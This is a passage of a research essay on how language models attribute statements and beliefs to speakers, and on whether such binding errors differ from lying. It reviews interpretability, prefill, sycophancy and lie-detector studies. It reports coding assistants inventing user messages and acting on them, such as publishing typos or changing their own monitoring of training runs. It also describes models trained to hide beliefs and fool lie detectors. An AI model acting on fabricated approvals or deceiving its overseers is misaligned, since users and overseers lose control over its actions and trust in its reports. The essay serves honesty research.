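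A model that scores 0.8 must be able to tell the speakers apart. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because a model that ignored the speakers and always gave the latest colour would score exactly zero. The question also asked only for the object's colour, so a model that scored near zero might still have answered correctly if asked what either speaker had said.

### The current speaker and the other one

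*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model separates the emotions of the two speakers in a conversation. Using dialogues in which the human's and the AI assistant's emotions were chosen independently, the researchers extracted directions for each speaker's emotion from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, once on the human's messages and once on the assistant's.

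The direction for an emotion such as sadness in the current speaker was much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The same was true of the direction for the other speaker's emotion, which was nearly perpendicular to the first. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with ordinary names. The model therefore seems to represent emotions as belonging to the current speaker or the other speaker, not specifically to the user or the assistant.

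Under this scheme, the user's sadness has to switch from one representation to the other when the assistant begins to speak. If the model misidentified where a message ended, it might attribute the sadness to the wrong party. But the model can also use a mention of a person to retrieve that person's emotion. In 16 short texts about two people with different emotions, a later mention of one person reactivated that person's emotion and not the other's. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find a reliable signal that keeps a character's emotion active throughout a text, so the model may retrieve it when needed, as models seem to do with characters' beliefs.

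A model's idea of the user also seems to include how users write. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's point of view and from the assistant's. They subtracted the average activations at the start of the assistant's reflections from those at the start of the user's. When they added the resulting direction at layer 11 while the model wrote requests, the requests became shorter and more casual. The requests' score for resembling real users' messages rose from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale, and subtracting the direction instead reduced it to 1.05.

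If role and style are linked in this way, the model might represent an unusually formal user as more like an assistant. The direction also represents users in general, not one particular person. In longer simulations, steering along it exaggerated the behaviour the researchers had asked for and could obscure differences between individual users.

A model can track whose turn it is while its own preferences still influence its predictions of what that person will say. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) had models predict a coin flip in the user's message, with one side of the coin paired with a harmful task. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families favoured the other side. A separate probe of the assistant's own preferences predicted which tasks produced the most bias. One likely reason for the bias is that training after pretraining usually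 corrects a model's predictions only for the assistant's words, so it provides no direct evidence about what users are like.

### Recognising its own text

A model can also judge authorship from the text alone. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed a model one text at a time and asked whether it had written that text. They counted how often "yes" was more likely for the model's own text than for a human's. The rate was between 52% and 66% on four sets of texts, compared with about 50%, or chance, for the version without chat training. When they compared texts of equal length, the model could barely tell its own writing from that of other AI assistants. It may have recognised an assistant's style more than its own.

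The researchers extracted a direction for "I wrote this" from 290 pairs that the model had judged correctly. Adding it in the middle layers made the model claim almost any text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing even its own. The judgement also changed when they altered only the activations at the text, not those at the answer position. So a model's record of who wrote a text can be changed without changing the text.

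### Words placed in the model's mouth

Many interfaces let someone write part of the assistant's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefilling to test whether a model uses its earlier activations to decide whether it meant to say something. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

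Lindsey then added a pattern representing "bread" to the activations at the original sentence, before the forced answer. The model now tended to accept the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, it disowned the answer significantly less often. As a control, Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the effect depended on the pattern matching the forced word and not just on the interference. Adding "bread" only after the forced answer had no similar effect. This suggests that the model compares its answer with what it had been about to say, much as people infer the source of a memory from indirect clues.

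The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the artificial patterns are unlike anything that occurs in a model's normal use. Lindsey also leaves open whether models attach such internal states to the assistant in particular, rather than to the user or someone else in the conversation. In a related test, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that large open models could detect an added pattern without reliably identifying what it represented.

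Prefilling can also show whether a model adopts an opinion when it mistakes someone else's words for its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions of taste, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games. They kept the questions a model answered the same way in seven wordings, then inserted text in the model's voice that argued for the opposite choice. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice and whether, when asked, it said the text was not its own.

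Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of these insertions and none of its genuine text. Its answers about authorship often didn't match its choices:

| Where the researchers inserted the text | Disowned it but followed it | Accepted it as its own but did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| The model's reasoning | 11% | 25% |

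In the last column, the model was wrong about who wrote the words but kept its usual preference. In the middle column, it was right about the writer but still followed the preference expressed in the words. An unfamiliar style mainly made the model more likely to deny writing the text, whereas an unfamiliar preference mainly made it more likely to return to its usual choice.

The model had to answer the authorship question without reasoning, so in some of the cases in the last column it may have failed to report what it had noticed. With the most effective questioning, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning. A model can also accept an earlier statement as its own and change its mind. Questions about authorship may partly measure something else, since Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim records of programming work as their own when the work had succeeded.

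### Assistants that credit their own words to the user

Users have reported the opposite mistake in ordinary work, where a model attributes its own words to the user. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), the developer Gareth Dwyer describes asking Claude Code for the five worst errors in a draft article. It found five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked why, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" On another occasion, it asked whether to continue a search for flights, then answered in Dwyer's voice, promising that he would check some of the routes himself.

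Young reports in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* that Claude Code wrote itself messages beginning with "Human:" while monitoring training runs. Some contained requests to change how it monitored the runs, and it did. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Someone replying to Young said that the assistant had asked whether to save some changes and then written "Yes, please commit" itself. When the user objected, the assistant acknowledged that the user had not written the message and said it would disregard it. A user of the programming tool Cursor reports in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that the agent acted on a message the user had not sent, which said "I choose B" in Chinese.

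These reports show that the mistake happens, but not how often, and the cause is unclear. In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer blames the surrounding software for labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. After readers reported similar problems in other products, he added that the fault seemed to occur when a conversation was close to the maximum length. If the software applied the wrong label, the model may have interpreted its input correctly. If the model produced the user's message itself, it wrongly continued the conversation as the user and then mistook the result for a real message. The complete sequence of tokens, with a record of which ones the model generated, would distinguish the two explanations.

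### From the wrong speaker to the wrong holder

A model that mistakes who said a sentence can also mistake whose belief it expresses, unless the sentence names the believer. "Anna thinks the cup is blue" names Anna, so a model that confuses the user's messages with the assistant's can still attribute the belief to her. In "I think the cup is blue", or just "The cup is blue", only the speaker's identity shows whose belief it is. The same is true of "Those are all intentional actually", so when Claude Code attributed that sentence to Dwyer, it also attributed to him an opinion about his typos that he didn't hold.

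Even if the model mistakes someone else's statement for its own, it may still have knowledge from training to fall back on, much as Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preferences. But it usually knows about the user's beliefs only from the conversation, so losing track of who said what should distort its picture of the user more easily than it changes its own beliefs. The exception is a fact that appears only in the conversation, such as the colour of the cup, because the model has no other evidence about it.

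So when a model loses track of who said something, that can sometimes make it lose track of who believes it, but not always. A direct test would vary the speaker and the believer separately, then ask the model both who said that the cup was blue and who believes it. Researchers could also steer the model along the "I wrote this" direction. If that changed only the answer about who said it, the model would be keeping separate records of the speaker and the believer.

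## Whether binding errors can make an honest model say false things

A model has recorded that the cup is red and that Anna thinks it is blue. The user asks what colour the cup is, and the model answers "blue". The argument that this answer is neither a lie nor ignorance has four steps:

1. An honest assertion draws on the speaker's own belief.
2. Models store contents in a format that different holders share, and they select the holder in a separate step.
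3. That step sometimes fails.
4. So some of a model's false assertions report someone else's belief, and these are neither lies nor the result of ignorance.

### Asserting and reading aloud

Philosophers disagree about whether people should assert only what they believe or only what they have good grounds for. In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher whose religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution, but who teaches it because she recognises the evidence for it. Lackey thinks the teacher does nothing wrong. If she is right, a speaker can properly assert something without believing it, and perhaps a language model can too.

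This doesn't defend the model that answers "blue". Anna missed the change of colour, so her belief isn't evidence of the cup's colour, and the answer is improper by either standard. The first step also concerns honesty, which is narrower than propriety. We could approve of the teacher's lesson and still say she isn't telling the class what she thinks.

The link between assertion and belief explains Moore's paradox. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without our knowing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because the first half presents the speaker as believing that it is raining and the second half denies that belief. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported the first test of whether language models recognise this. They gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether a speaker called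 Robin was making sense. All the models except Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning switched on ranked these sentences as people do, below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions. Rewording the sentences did not generally make them more acceptable, so the models had not just memorised one bad phrase.

The researchers then changed the situation instead of the words. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because she is merely reading out the first half. The models' acceptance of such remarks rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. For ordinary sentences in the same setting, it rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which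 was not on the worksheet, it fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

A model that presents Anna's belief as fact is doing something like reading her line aloud from a worksheet, but the user can't see the worksheet and takes the line as the model's own assertion.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about what a speaker would say. In a standard mathematical model of conversation, the listener infers the speaker's situation *s* from the utterance *u*:

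*L*(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*(*u* | *s*),

where *P*(*s*) is how likely the situation was beforehand and *S*(*u* | *s*) is how likely a speaker in that situation would be to say *u*. A listener who follows this rule should never trace a sentence to a situation in which no speaker would say it.

The researchers asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations, and separately which situations could explain what she had said. In one situation, she has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. Nearly all the models expected her to say that it was not safe, following her belief rather than her evidence. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models, and Claude Haiku 5.5, ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it". But when interpreting her words, most of these models accepted that she might have said it in this situation. Without reasoning, the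 models made this kind of error in 2% to 34% of the situations where it was possible, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the figure was 27% to 58%. The models seem to have applied a rule they remembered, since the Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces.

The models therefore predict that speakers will assert what they believe, which fits the first step. But the speaker was always Robin, so the study doesn't show that the models' own assertions follow this norm. The mismatch between the models' two sets of answers is a reason for caution, because a model may represent the rule about assertion without using it to check its own answers.

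### Whose reality the model reads out

The second step relies mainly on the finding that a character's belief and a conflicting fact share a value slot, and that a separate router selects between them. The "fact" in those experiments was a sentence in the prompt, so one could object that the router only selects between what Anna believes and what the story states, and that neither is the model's own belief.

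But a model can have beliefs about a story. If it believes the cup in a novel is red and tells the user the cup is blue, it has contradicted its own belief. And many texts in a conversation aren't fiction. When a user describes their kitchen or pastes in a maintenance report, the text may be the model's only source of information about something real.

Facts that a model learned in training are a harder case, because the router experiments did not cover them. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They used science questions that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly, but got wrong when the user added a remark like "I believe the answer is (B)". They copied activations at the end of the prompt from the run without the remark into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see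 at which layers this restored the correct answer. For comparison, they used a prompt with no opinion in which two answers had swapped letters, so that the correct answer moved, for example, from D to B.

In Llama 3.1 8B, copying had almost no effect on the relabelled question before layer 17, where the model retrieves an answer. With the user's opinion, copying began to have an effect around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the end of the prompt several layers before retrieval and then directs it to the wrong option. A small set of early attention heads carried the user's answer, while later heads carried whichever answer the model was about to give. Removing the early heads eliminated most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

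This resembles the second step of the argument, since the same later heads retrieve the answer whether or not the user has influenced it. But these early heads carry information about which answer the user prefers, whereas a router selects between a belief and a fact without carrying either value. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads represent this preference as the user's. Researchers could test this by removing the heads and asking the model, "Which answer did I say I believed?" If the model could no longer reply correctly, the heads would be part of its record of the user's belief.

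### How often the selection fails

The evidence for the third step is weaker. The router experiments forced models to report the wrong belief, and most measurements of spontaneous binding errors come from long lists of names and attributes, which are unlike most conversations.

Some errors occur in more natural text without any interference. Models fail false-belief tests, and programming assistants have attributed their own messages to users, although other faults could explain both. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, found a clearer case. They gave a model short texts that specified the genders of people in stereotypically male and female jobs. When a text went against the stereotype, the model was more likely to name the wrong gender. Its internal link between the person and the gender was also more often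 wrong, though less often than its answer. Some of the errors therefore seem to arise in the binding itself. However, these errors are about a person's gender, not about who holds a belief, and Dai, Heinzerling and Inui later found almost no effect of stereotypes on binding in a similar test.

The third step requires only that the selection sometimes fails, which is very likely. How much this matters in practice depends on how often it happens. Suppose somebody in the conversation has a false belief about the answer to one question in 20, and the model's selection fails in 2% of these cases. One answer in 1,000 would then report the wrong person's belief. If 5% of the model's answers were false overall, these failures would account for about one false answer in 50. Nobody has measured these rates in real conversations.

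### A slip or a new belief

Even if the selection fails, the model might have come to believe the cup is blue. By Ren and colleagues' standard, a model that answers "blue" to every neutral question believes the cup is blue, and its answer is an honest mistake. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard, based on five answers from the default assistant.

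A prompt can apparently change a belief in this sense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say it wasn't. Telling it "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, so they doubt that Gemini was just following instructions. They think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

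The conclusion therefore holds only for failures that don't spread to the model's other answers and actions. Suppose the model says once that the cup is blue, but says it's red when the user rewords the question and recommends red paint for touching up a chip. The first answer was then a slip. If the model always speaks and acts as if the cup is blue, it has a false belief, even if a binding error caused that belief.

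A model can say things it doesn't treat as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, then used a truth probe to score statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The probe gave the characters' mistaken beliefs a score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the characters would also have believed. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that these statements appeared in the user's messages, so the scores may not show what happens inside a model when it makes such a statement itself.

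The answer also depends on how we define honesty. If honesty means asserting only what one believes, a slip is not an honest assertion. But when we call a person honest, we usually mean that they try to say what they believe, and misspeaking once doesn't make them a liar. Zheng and colleagues' study included a situation like this, in which Robin was exhausted and had meant to say a different sentence. An honest model can say false things in the same way, if something goes wrong between its belief and its words.

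### How to tell the causes apart

When a model repeats someone's false belief, the cause could be wrong binding (which here includes selecting the wrong holder's belief), deference to the user, updating on what seems to be evidence, or adopting a persona. The wrong answer looks the same in each case. The table shows what each explanation predicts if researchers change one thing at a time.

| Change | Wrong binding | Deference | Updating | Persona |
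|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people with different beliefs | More errors, including beliefs the user does not share | No change | Depends on who agrees and how reliable they are | No change |
| People who are harder to tell apart | More swaps between them | No change | No change if they are equally reliable | No change |
| A third party makes the claim instead of the user | Errors continue, perhaps less often | Effect mostly disappears | Effect depends on who is better informed | Effect depends on whom the model is playing |
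| A greater reward for agreement | No change | More agreement | No change | No change |
| An intervention that makes the router select reality | Correct answer returns | Unclear | New belief remains | Unclear |

"Harder to tell apart" means harder by whatever the model uses to distinguish people, such as their binding tags. Similar names alone may make no difference, as in the experiments on lists. In the third row, binding errors might become less common because the user and the assistant both say "I", while a third party doesn't.

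The router intervention can't distinguish wrong binding from deference, because training may have taught the model to select the user's belief to please them, and the intervention might correct that too. The reward for agreement does distinguish the two. To rule out updating, the false belief should come from someone like Anna, who missed the change. Persona adoption should affect many related answers, whereas a binding error should affect only one.

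No published study appears to have made all five changes, though several have made one or two. Shapira and colleagues varied the source of a claim and whether the user would see the answer. Their results favour updating over a wish to please as the explanation. One result is also evidence against the models simply losing track of where a claim came from. When a user reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most models followed it nearly as often as when the tool returned it directly. They were much less likely to follow the user's own opinion, so they must have distinguished between two kinds of claim from the user.

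Other studies have refined the comparison between sources. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares claims from the user with claims from friends, experts, written sources and another AI. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) changes only who endorses the suggested answer, and copies the activations for the endorsement between prompts. *Pander Score* (2026) tries to rule out updating by asking about matters where the user is unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks. Chen and colleagues came closest to a router intervention on a user's opinion when they removed attention heads, but a model might need those heads for deference, updating or binding.

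None of these studies appears to vary the number of people with beliefs or how easily the model can tell them apart, the two changes that would best distinguish wrong binding from other explanations. Researchers could start with questions that a model answers correctly, then add between one and eight people who each give a different wrong answer, with a note that they all guessed at random. If the model repeated the guesses more often as the number of people grew, neither deference to the user nor sensible updating would explain it.

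### Reading the model's record of a text

To recognise a slip, we need to know what the model had recorded before it answered. Feng and colleagues built a tool for this, which they call propositional probes. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", it should extract WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). One set of probes detects names, countries, jobs and foods in the activations of Tulu 2 13B. For each country, job or food, the tool then finds the name with the strongest link to it. The strength of the link between activations *x* and *y* is

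*d*(*x*, *y*) = *x*ᵀ*US*²*U*ᵀ*y*,

where *U* contains 50 directions that carry binding information, out of 5,120 dimensions in all, and *S* gives more weight to the important ones. In other words, the tool compares binding tags and largely ignores the words they belong to. To find these directions, the researchers moved the tags of two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who went with what. They then calculated which changes to the activations would restore the right answer.

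Each text contained six propositions about two people. The researchers scored the tool by dividing the number of propositions in both its list and the correct list by the number in either. If the tool's only error is giving one job to the wrong person, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. They compared the tool with asking the model directly.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
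| Short stories that begin "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The model's record of the stories stayed mostly correct even when its answers were wrong. The argument about binding errors depends on this combination, but here an instruction or special training caused the wrong answers, not somebody's false belief. The tool also got all six propositions right in only 55% of the English stories.

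Propositional probes can't yet identify beliefs. In the cup example, they would have to extract both Colour(cup, red) and Believes(Anna, Colour(cup, blue)). Probes that couldn't extract the belief might link both colours to the cup and report a contradiction that isn't there. They might also link blue to Anna without showing whether she believes the cup is blue or owns a blue coat. The binding measure was already noisy with three people in the text. Chalmers adds that such probes can find only the kinds of proposition that researchers have anticipated, so they fall well short of the thought log he proposes.

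Even a perfect log might not be enough to distinguish a slip from a lie, because in both cases the model's record contains "red" and its answer is "blue". The log would also have to show why the model gave that answer, or researchers would have to test the model with changes like those in the table of predictions.

### What honesty benchmarks count as a lie

Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark compares what a model says under pressure with what it believes. To establish the belief, it asks a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, adds two indirect questions. In early 2025, the share of scenarios in which models lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for the other models it tested.

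MASK would count some binding errors as lies. Suppose a manager in a scenario insists that a product is safe. The model writes that the product is safe, but says otherwise when asked neutrally. It may have lied under pressure, or it may have reported the manager's belief as fact. Ren and colleagues avoid scenarios that offer new evidence, because these could change the model's belief, but they don't control for the presence of someone else's opinion. Such a control would include the manager's opinion without giving the model any reason to agree.

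One test checked whether models admit to lying. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, a follow-up question removed the pressure and asked about the earlier statement. The model's replies agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. But a model that had mixed up two people's beliefs might also answer correctly the second time. It would say "The product is safe" in one message and "I don't believe that" in the next, which together make a Moorean sentence.

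Smith and colleagues raise a different problem: a model may treat the scenarios as fiction. In one scenario, the president asks the model, cast as a secret service agent, whether some documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a dramatic scene in which it described its own posture and facial expression. When asked who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model was writing a story, the false statement belongs to the secret service agent, as a lie in a novel belongs to the character who tells it.

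Newer tests cover more kinds of dishonesty. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the Liars' Bench dataset includes models that leave out important facts or evade questions with irrelevant truths. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tried to ensure that the models in their tests believe the opposite of what they say. They point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the words as a reflex. They examined seven groups of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

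Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models that reveal a belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French. Asked directly, it answers that it has no information about the user's gender. Lie detectors that use a model's activations or output probabilities had a typical accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that had been told to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the new models, where 0.5 is guessing. Another AI that read the new models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning reveals their beliefs.

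### Lie detectors that ignore the holder

A lie detector has to compare a statement with somebody's belief. Suppose a user asks a model to play a flat-earther, and the model says the earth is flat. A detector that uses the assistant's belief will flag this as a lie, even though the user asked for the performance. Using the character's belief avoids that mistake, but the detector may then miss a dangerous falsehood in a serious conversation if the model has slipped into a character who believes it.

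Von Klinski and colleagues used the assistant's belief as their standard, because a falsehood can harm the user whatever the model's reason for saying it. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the default assistant and half from 15 characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. They tested eight existing detectors. At first, the false answers followed a prompt describing the character and the true ones followed the assistant's prompt, so a detector could succeed by recognising the prompt. They therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

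Another test used a character who privately holds a false belief, such as Nora, who thinks 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt doesn't instruct the model to express this belief, so a detector that rates Nora's answer as true may be detecting her belief instead of the assistant's. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

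| What the detector learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Private false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own examples | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

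Nora's belief misled the second detector much more than the third, but the third did worse than guessing when both answers followed the same character prompt. Many of the detectors had learned to recognise something other than lying. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Seven of the eight existing detectors scored below 0.4, apparently because they treated disobedience as a sign of dishonesty. The eighth did well, but it had ranked false answers above true ones in several other tests.

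The researchers' own detector avoided these mistakes because they included examples in which the model had to give a false answer to follow its instructions. It would probably still classify a binding error as a lie. If a model believes the cup is red but says "blue", a good detector of statements that contradict the assistant's belief should flag the answer, whether or not the model was trying to deceive anyone. A detector that tracks other people's beliefs might miss the error, because Anna does believe the cup is blue.

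Mistaking a binding error for a lie is tolerable in a warning system, since the user should hear about the false answer either way. The mistake matters more if a company uses the detector as evidence that a model is scheming, or trains the model against it. Training that discourages lying might not stop a model from confusing two people's beliefs, and could teach it to avoid mentioning beliefs at all.

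### Does a binding error excuse anyone?

Someone who forgets where they heard a rumour and repeats it as fact is not lying, but we may still blame them for carelessness. Similarly, a model that reports Anna's belief by mistake is wrong but not lying. The mistake is less excusable if the model could easily have checked, for instance by rereading the text, and even less so if it repeats the answer after the user objects. We can decide whether a model lied without settling whether models can be blamed for anything.

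The developer doesn't have the same excuse. It chose how to train and test the model, and it can measure how often the model reports other people's beliefs as facts. The more predictable the failure, the harder it is to excuse releasing the model without a warning or safeguard. If a hospital's model reads a patient's guess about their illness and states it as the diagnosis, the harm is the same as if the model had lied.

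The cause still affects what the developer should do. Smith and colleagues argue that ordinary testing and training can probably deal with sycophancy, whereas a model that deceives strategically might work against the tests. Binding errors are like sycophancy in this respect, because a confused model isn't trying to hide its confusion, but they may need a different remedy. Shapira and colleagues found that measures against sycophancy can also make models ignore reliable sources, so a developer who mistook binding errors for sycophancy might make a model more stubborn without making it better at tracking who believes what.

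"The model confused two people's beliefs" could also become a convenient excuse for a company whose product flatters its users or misleads them about its own safety. The company should have to support that explanation with evidence, for example by showing that the error also occurs with a third party's belief, that it doesn't depend on whether agreement is rewarded, and that correcting whose belief the model selects internally restores the right answer.
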